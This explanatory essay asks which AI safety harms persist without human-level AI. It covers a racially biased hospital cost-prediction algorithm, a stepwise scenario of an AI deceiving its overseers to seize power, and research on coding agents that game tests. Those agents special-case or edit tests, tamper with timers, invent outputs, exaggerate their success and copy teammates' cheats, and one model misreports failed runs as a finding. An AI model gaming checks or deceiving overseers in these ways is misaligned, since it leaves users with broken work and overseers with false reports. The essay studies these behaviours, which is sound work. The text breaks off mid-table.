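# Safety problems that persist even if human-level AI is never reached

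## What the question asks and how to test whether a problem needs general intelligence

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse, and how to prevent it. The best-known concerns in the field are about AI that could do nearly all the thinking work people do. Most researchers think no such AI exists yet, but OpenAI and several other companies are trying to build it. In the worst scenarios, people permanently lose control of it.

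Many people doubt that anyone will build human-level AI, but some safety problems don't depend on it. A bank can turn away good borrowers because of a badly chosen formula, and a chatbot can talk someone into a foolish purchase. Neither system needs general intelligence to do this, so even the doubters have reason to pay attention to AI safety. The question is which safety problems would remain if human-level AI never arrived, and how anyone could tell. We can answer it without settling whether the doubters are right.

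### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people mean quite different things by the term. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* compares four prominent definitions. Researchers at Google DeepMind grade a system on how many tasks it can do and how well it does each compared with people skilled at the task. A system that matches the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks counts as "competent AGI". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, defines AGI as AI at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 co-authors listed ten cognitive capabilities and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% of the human level overall. It was close to human level in reading, writing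 and maths but far below it in memory.

From here on, human-level AI means AI that does nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well and as reliably. This is close to Hinton's wording, with reliability added because a system that does a job brilliantly four times out of five still needs someone to check its work every time.

On looser definitions, AI has already reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. As Johnson summarises their argument for the University of California, no person knows everything or masters every task, so it makes little sense to demand that of a machine. The four academics instead require abilities across several domains and real depth within them. They sort the evidence into tiers, from adequate conversation, to olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving, to revolutionary discoveries,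 and judge that large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots) have cleared all but the top tier. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, since a benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions.

Others date AGI's arrival differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it arrived when models mastered language, because such models can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test,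 and that no generally accepted test exists.

Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare the machine with. Chen and colleagues compare it with a single person, who knows little about most things, while the stricter definitions compare it with the people who do each job, across nearly every job. Someone who accepts the looser standard will find it odd to ask what happens if human-level AI never arrives, but will still want to know which harms come from generality and which from much simpler capabilities.

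### Three ways of never getting there

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, considers it plausible that AI progress slows or levels off before 2030, for instance because data or energy runs short. It also considers it plausible that progress holds its recent pace or accelerates dramatically. Even if AI stopped improving, people could go on deploying the same models in offices, hospitals and control rooms for decades, giving them more access each year.

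Capability could instead keep rising but stay uneven, which researchers often call "jagged" capability. Systems would surpass experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Nothing would cap any particular skill, so a system could find software flaws better than any person and still be unfit to run a small office. Of the ways AI might never reach human level, this one leaves the most room for new dangers, because the next skill to improve may be a dangerous one.

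Governments could also halt development by law or treaty. The problems that remain would then depend on what the halt covers. A ban on training stronger models would leave existing ones in use, and a model is hard to recall once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. A ban might also exclude the simple scoring formulas that banks and hospitals use, because few people think of those as dangerous AI.

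People who doubt that AI will reach human level do not always say whether they expect progress to stall or abilities to stay uneven. Someone who expects a stall can plan around today's models, but lasting unevenness requires planning for skills that no system has yet.

### Where capability stands in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about how the prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and reported a day later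 that every step was valid.

AI performance on software tasks has climbed similarly. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or a day and a half of office work. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the model. Stronger models have followed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The same month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable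 answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

AI models have done less well at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do as part of their normal work. None met the institute's standard for employees on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index.

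*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in an earlier round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. However, Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, so the set contained only tasks that AI had not yet taken over.

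Reliability is the other weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when the researchers required consistency across repeated tries and variants. Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use.

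The drop still matters because errors compound. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step of a job right 97% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 74% of the time and fifty steps about 22% of the time.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, falls somewhere between the enthusiasts and the critics. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he sets the bar at the level of most human experts on most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He asked it to rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. The first version was accurate but joyless, the next was a children's game, and the model detected neither problem on its own. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. Kelly and colleagues found plenty of simple errors, but mostly in reading images, while Mollick's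 trials were mainly in writing, code and research, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

On the definition adopted above, then, human-level AI has not arrived. What exists is a very uneven profile with an extraordinary top end.

### Four concerns

Specification gaming means satisfying the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they build the system to maximise a measurable proxy. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera shows no mess can also earn it by covering the camera.

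A delegation failure happens when someone gives a system a task with the wrong authority, information or supervision. The system is typically an agent, a program in which a model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending payments, and then acts on the results. Suppose an office manager gives an agent access to the company account and tells it to pay the outstanding invoices. The agent pays one that is in dispute because nobody told it about the dispute.

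Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Scholars dispute whether it requires intent, a question that is hard to apply to software. If a company tunes a sales chatbot on completed purchases, the chatbot could drift towards telling hesitant customers that the offer ends tonight, whether or not it does, simply because saying so increases sales.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance in conditions that differ from those a system was built for. It becomes a public danger when the system helps run critical infrastructure such as power, transport or communications. For example, a program that forecasts electricity demand from twenty years of records might underestimate demand during a heatwave hotter than any in the data. If every grid operator in the region used that program, they could all run short of power on the same afternoon. Engineers call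 this a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a design, a dependency or a blind spot.

### Earlier versions of the idea

This line of thought goes back to at least 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treated accidents in machine learning as an engineering subject. Their five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (the term for specification gaming when the objective is a training reward or a test score), supervision that takes too much time or money to apply often, unsafe exploration, and shifts between training conditions and real ones. They set aside scenarios involving superintelligent machines because they thought accidents could be discussed productively, and more precisely, without them. Their running example was a robot that cleans up messes in an office.

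Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, set aside the worry about general-purpose agents and asked which large-scale dangers would remain if advanced AI turned out to be narrow and not agentic. One was manipulation, and his reasons still seem sound. There is plenty of data on what influences people, the task of influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly, so the data stays useful. A narrow system could therefore become very good at manipulation. He was much less worried about centralised services such as the power grid, because he thought failures there were predictable and expected ordinary precautions to handle them, especially since people mistrust AI. He called the exercise speculative. His reassurance about infrastructure relies heavily on that mistrust, which protects a grid only if its operators act on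 it.

Marcus, who regards large language models as a detour from general intelligence, put the argument most bluntly. When GPT-4 was new, he wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his near-term fear was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable but widely deployed systems with access to the outside world. He sees power, which in practice often means access, as the critical variable, since a fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

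That seems right but incomplete, because access and ability do not vary separately. Nobody gave the chatbots of 2015 free access to a company's servers, because the chatbots could do nothing useful there. People give a system access when it looks competent, and they give it more as it becomes more competent. So even when a system's intelligence does not directly cause a harm, the harm can still depend a good deal on the system having seemed intelligent enough to be given access.

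### The independence test

To get beyond general statements of this kind one needs a way of checking particular harms. The check proposed here, the independence test, is a home-made device with no standing in the literature. It asks whether a harm would still occur if someone replaced the system with a less capable one that had the same objective, the same access and the same users. The procedure is short:

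1. List the steps of the harm in order, from the design decision to the person who suffers.
2. Beside each step, name the ability that the system needed for it. Often the answer is none, because people or institutions carried out that step.
3. Look for a simpler system that produced the same harm. A real one counts for more than an imagined one.

A spam filter can cause harm without general ability. If it scores an email about a hospital appointment as spam, a rule moves the email to a folder that nobody opens, and the patient misses the appointment. Only the scoring takes any ability, and crude filters that counted suspicious words made the same mistake decades ago. If one of those replaced a modern filter, the patient would still miss the appointment.

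Other harms require only a narrow skill, meaning strong performance in one domain, perhaps beyond any human expert. Misuse of specialised biological or hacking skill is an example. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and that large-scale cyberattacks do not require general intelligence either. In the bioweapon case, a person supplies the motive, the plan and the physical work, and the model supplies the missing biological skill. The attack may fail without that skill, but it would be unaffected if the model were bad at unrelated tasks such as poetry or contract law.

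Finally, a harm may need general ability, meaning ability at or near the human level across most kinds of cognitive work. A harm that needs only fluent language does not belong in this group, because models wrote fluently for years while failing at much of what an office worker does in a morning. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, would call any fluent model general.

The test has three limits. First, it sorts kinds of harm but doesn't measure how much harm occurs. A weaker system may cause the same harm a hundred times less often, or less convincingly, and that difference can matter more than the classification. Second, the test assumes the weaker system has the same access, which is artificial because a visibly weaker system would not have been given it. Third, the answer to the third step depends on how one describes the harm. For example, "a customer lost money" has many more simple precedents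 than "a customer lost money after three weeks of personal conversation."

### A harm that does seem to need general ability

The test is useful only if some problems fail it. A candidate for failing is the scenario people tend to have in mind when they call AI safety science fiction, in which a system deceives its overseers over a long period to seize power.

| Step of the harm | Ability the step needs |
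| --- | --- |
| The system pursues an aim of its own across months of unrelated work | Long-term planning and memory |
| It works out when people are watching and what they check | A good model of its overseers and of its own situation |
| It behaves well whenever it might be caught | Near-perfect consistency over thousands of tasks |
| It gathers money, computing power and access | Hacking, commerce and persuasion, each at a professional level |
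| It holds on when people notice and fight back | Improvisation against capable opponents in unfamiliar conditions |

Simpler systems have shown parts of this sequence. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, which covers some of the second row. But no documented system has completed the sequence, and the later rows require many different skills at once. Consistency alone is hard to achieve. A system with a 99% chance of keeping up the pretence on any given day has less than a 3% chance of keeping it up for a year, if each day is independent and every slip is noticed. Transformer also concedes to the sceptics that loss of control relies on AGI, although it says many other serious risks do not.

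Takeover therefore belongs with the problems that need general ability, though less clearly than the spam filter belongs in its group. Overseers miss some of a system's slips, perhaps most of them, which weakens the arithmetic about consistency. A system also might not need every human skill. If it far surpassed people at hacking and persuasion, it might succeed despite large gaps elsewhere, much as a human conspirator can pay others to do what he cannot. People who doubt that AI will reach human level can set takeover aside with some confidence if they expect progress to stall near today's level, but they have a weaker case if they expect capability to keep rising unevenly.

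## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

An algorithm widely used in US hospitals did harm with one narrow skill, forecasting medical costs, whereas an AI takeover would require many skills at once. The algorithm was a statistical predictor that had no goals of its own, could not act and could not use language, so too much intelligence can't explain the harm.

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the few patients who need them most. The software in this case was Impact Pro, made by Optum, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total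 medical spending in the following year.

Spending was a sensible thing to predict because insurers record every payment, while hospitals have no record of how much help a patient will need next year. Sick people also cost more to treat, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. But spending also depends on how easily a patient can get care. Someone who cannot take time off work, or who distrusts doctors, costs less than an equally ill person who attends every appointment. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A model can learn this difference from past costs and procedures, even without data on race. Anyone who then reads the score as a measure of illness will underestimate how ill patients are if they have missed care.

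### Equal scores, unequal illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm's inputs and scores alongside the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers seldom get. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital prompted their doctor to consider enrolment.

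The researchers first compared the scores with actual costs and found that the algorithm predicted costs well. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

The researchers then compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the result does not depend on how doctors record diagnoses. Differences in spending explained the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Less of that spending went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits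 and dialysis, as one might expect if treatment often came late.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm is unlikely to close it completely, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year that an algorithm would have to predict.

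### Why more accuracy does not help

In a made-up example, Anna and Ruth each have four chronic conditions. Anna lives near a clinic and gets all the treatment she needs, which will cost $12,000 next year. Ruth has no car and no sick leave, so she will miss $5,000 worth of care and cost only $7,000. Helen has two conditions, which will cost $6,000 to treat, and will also have a $3,000 elective operation. The programme takes anyone with predicted spending above $8,000.

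| Patient | Chronic conditions | Crude prediction of cost | Perfect prediction of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 4 | $9,500 | $12,000 |
| Ruth | 4 | $9,500 | $7,000 |
| Helen | 2 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

The crude model uses only the number of conditions each patient has, and predicts the average cost for that number. Its predictions are off by about $2,700 per patient, yet it selects the two sickest patients, Anna and Ruth. The perfect model selects Anna and Helen. To predict cost perfectly, it had to account for Ruth's missed care and Helen's operation, neither of which is relevant to who needs a nurse.

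In symbols, a patient's spending is C = kN − d + e, where N is the number of conditions, k is the cost of treating one fully, d is the value of care the patient goes without, and e is any other spending. As a model gets better at predicting spending, its score gets closer to C. Anna and Ruth have the same N and e, so the gap between their scores approaches the difference in their d, which is $5,000, and making the model more accurate cannot close it.

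*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a more general result. Suppose that, among people who match on every other input, an extra input rises with the proxy but falls with the outcome that matters, or the reverse. If the full model's prediction is linear in that input, a model without it predicts the real outcome at least as well. The paper's main illustration comes from policing. If two people have identical arrest records, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model can therefore improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime.

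They also tried this on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. Both models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more Black patients and more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

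Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that extra information does help, however, if the proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise. Predicting cost more accurately doesn't fix the problem here because cost differs systematically from illness.

Where that pattern is absent, predicting cost may not cause the same harm. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two cost models sold by their employer, the consultancy Milliman. They used patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Among patients in the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients of similar ages had 21.7. Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past spending helped, which fits the result about extra inputs.

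Their figures also point to a simpler reason. Across the whole sample, Black and White patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions, and care for Black patients cost slightly more, at $978 a month compared with $915. This population therefore lacked the spending gap that caused the problem at the hospital Obermeyer studied, at least for diagnosed illnesses. Rode and Leida acknowledge that their test could not detect undiagnosed illness.

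### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. One predicted "avoidable" costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of those patients |
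| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also captured less of the spending, so a hospital that cared only about its bills would have had a reason to keep predicting costs. The choice depends on what the programme is for, so a hospital cannot settle it with statistics.

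The team also worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of diagnoses is a better target than cost, but it still misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about diabetes, where a model can predict diagnoses well and still underestimate the risk for untested minority patients.

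In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the released synthetic data and found that even a model trained to predict health underpredicted Black patients' illness relative to White patients', by a small margin of 0.13 conditions. They warn that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome.

They also found that the cost-based score underestimated illness in very sick patients of both races. When they converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, the average prediction was 1.35, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But for the 3% of records with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions, it predicted 4.3 conditions when the patients had 7.7. The score was also too low for a broader group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which included 49%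 of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients'. Some of the racial gap therefore came from the score understating serious illness in everyone, because a larger share of Black patients were seriously ill. There was also a gap between Black and White patients within the broader group.

### The response since 2019

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. That was true but did not answer the criticism. On 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators called on the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

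Doctors corrected only a little of the algorithm's error. Optum's stronger objection, reported in Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), was that the researchers' conclusion was "misleading" because hospitals also relied on doctors' judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked how much difference that judgment made. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%.

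The analyst Cynthia Burghard asked in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* whether the fault lay with the tool or with how a hospital used it. She noted that the study covered a single medical centre, and that good practice is to combine such scores with other information. Both are fair points about how far the 2019 numbers generalise. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs. If that was the goal, predicting cost did not match it, even before any hospital misused the score.

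Hospitals might not have done better by going back to human judgment alone. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that his team had compared algorithms with human decisions in health, criminal justice and education. In those unpublished comparisons, he said, the algorithms were biased but the people were more biased.

Other studies support the finding. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports the same bias in models trained on a nationally representative US survey. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used a different method, which measures how a model's performance changes as it learns from more data. They found a difference between high-risk Black and White patients when the model predicted cost, but not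 when it predicted chronic conditions. The survey study and the manufacturer's analysis are stronger evidence of how widespread the problem is than the work of Zanger-Tishler or Modenesi, because both teams reused data modelled on the original hospital's.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organisations that use such tools, that routine accuracy checks would not have caught the problem with this algorithm. To catch it, someone has to write down what the algorithm should predict and compare that with what it does predict.

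### Is this specification gaming?

The algorithm fits the definition given earlier because it met its stated objective in a way that defeated the objective's purpose. The word "gaming" fits less well. Systems that search for loopholes try out actions to see which ones raise their score, but this model was fitted to past records and had no way to do that. In *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer told Healthcare Innovation that algorithms do what we tell them to do, and that we should be angry with ourselves instead of with the algorithms.

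It seems best to treat the case as the most basic form of specification gaming, in which the proxy is bad but the system does not search for ways to exploit it. The lack of search limits the harm, because even a perfect cost predictor would do no more than reproduce the existing gap in spending. The harm from a system that can search for new ways to raise its score is not limited in this way.

Under the independence test, this problem clearly does not depend on human-level AI. People chose the target and set the cut-offs, and the software only forecast bills. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's spending would have passed over many of the same people. Burghard described Optum's product as a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence.

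A system with general intelligence might have noticed the mistake and asked whether the hospital really wanted to know about spending, but general intelligence would not have guaranteed this. Many capable people worked with these scores for years, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

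## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

The hospital's cost predictor had a bad target but could not search for ways to exploit it. Coding agents can search for such exploits because they can run the software they write, check the result and try again, often with nobody watching.

Programmers check software with tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. A test of an adding function might give it 2 and 3 and check that it returns 5. Developers also use tests to train coding agents through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many things and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. The agent receives a problem, writes code, and earns a reward if the code passes. Nobody has to read the code, so the process is easy to repeat.

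When a coding agent is scored by tests, a trick that passes them scores as well as a real solution. An agent asked to write an addition function can special-case a test by returning 5 for the inputs 2 and 3 without adding them. It can edit the test to match whatever its code produces. It can also fake a result, for example by tampering with the clock that times its program. Anyone who trusts the tests then ends up with software that doesn't work. Researchers call all of these tricks cheating, without implying anything about the agent's motive.

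This behaviour is older than coding agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained that rewarding the boat along the way had changed which behaviour earned the most reward. The agent could find this strategy without understanding races because it had a score and many attempts.

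### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For a coding agent, a policy can be as simple as "submit this program". Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns on the real objective, and J_proxy(π) what it earns on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

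J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the measured score and makes the real result worse.

Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The function should be right for every year from 1801 to 2200, but the tests cover only 1900 (no), 2000 (yes), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes).

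| Program | Tests passed, out of 4 | Years right, out of 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says yes to every year divisible by 4 | 3 | 397 |
| Says yes to 2000 and 2024, and no to everything else | 4 | 305 |
| Applies the full rule | 4 | 400 |

The divisible-by-4 program gets only three years wrong, but one of them is 1900, so it fails a test. The program that lists two leap years passes every test but gets 95 years wrong. Replacing the first program with the list raises the test score and lowers the real score, so these tests are hackable. The tests also give the list and the full rule the same score, so training on them would not favour the correct program.

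Whether the tests are hackable depends on which programs the agent can write. If it could write only the divisible-by-4 program and the full rule, the same four tests would rank them correctly. A more capable agent can write more programs, and some of the additional ones are cheats.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is very hard to avoid in general. If an agent can vary its behaviour freely, including by choosing at random between actions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the real objective does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as the weights. With any other proxy, the agent can change those frequencies in a way that raises the proxy's total and lowers the real objective's.

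When the agent has a finite list of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition, according to the corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

This definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable even if no training run would ever move from the better policy to the worse one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy that correlates with the real objective is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the real objective than some reference policy. If the reference is the divisible-by-4 program, an agent that ended up with the list would have hacked the tests, but one that ended up with the full rule would not have. The looser definition is closer to everyday usage. Skalse and colleagues chose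 the strict one because it suits designers who can't predict where training will lead.

### How often agents cheat

In 2025, METR found that leading models frequently cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces results from one METR experiment in which the cheating rate was 80% under the original instructions. Some methods were elaborate, as when models such as OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that reports the time, which misled the program that scored their work.

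Cheating is hard to count on ordinary coding tasks because an agent may have passed the tests honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made honest passes impossible. They took 103 short programming problems and 349 repair tasks from real software projects, and used a language model to alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test expected a wrong answer, while in the other, two tests expected different answers to the same question. They instructed agents to follow the specification and to stop and report any flawed test, so they could count every pass as cheating.

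GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong test. When one test required a value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text. Other agents counted how many times a test had called their function and changed the answer on the second call. Claude models mostly used the simpler method of editing the tests.

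These rates measure what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, which is unusual, so they do not estimate how much everyday code is fake. Rogero cites a study of everyday use by the research group Transluce, which checked real sessions between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case.

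*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports similar behaviour outside programming. In one of its eight settings, a model had to record confirmed sales on the last day of a quarter, and the valid ones fell short of its quota. Models often reached the quota by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, models had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings.

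### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a separate session of one of six commercial models. The coding problems came from ImpossibleBench, and each had one faulty test. The rules forbade special-casing the test and let agents report the fault instead.

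When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could open a shared record of their teammates' previous submissions, which marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive the sentence.

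Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. First, agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Second, the record shows agents working code for a test that no correct program can pass. This must matter a good deal, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Warnings from honest teammates helped mainly when they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labelled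 as accepted.

The effect faded quickly outside the conversation in which it arose. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others cheated 2% of the time. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

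The 94% figure comes from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only model used in the first 14 experiments. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Contagion therefore depends on the model and set-up, and developers can apparently avoid it, at least on problems like these.

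### Better tests and clearer instructions

An engineer might blame all this on ordinary carelessness in the set-up and suggest better tests and clearer instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried several such changes on the tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
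| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
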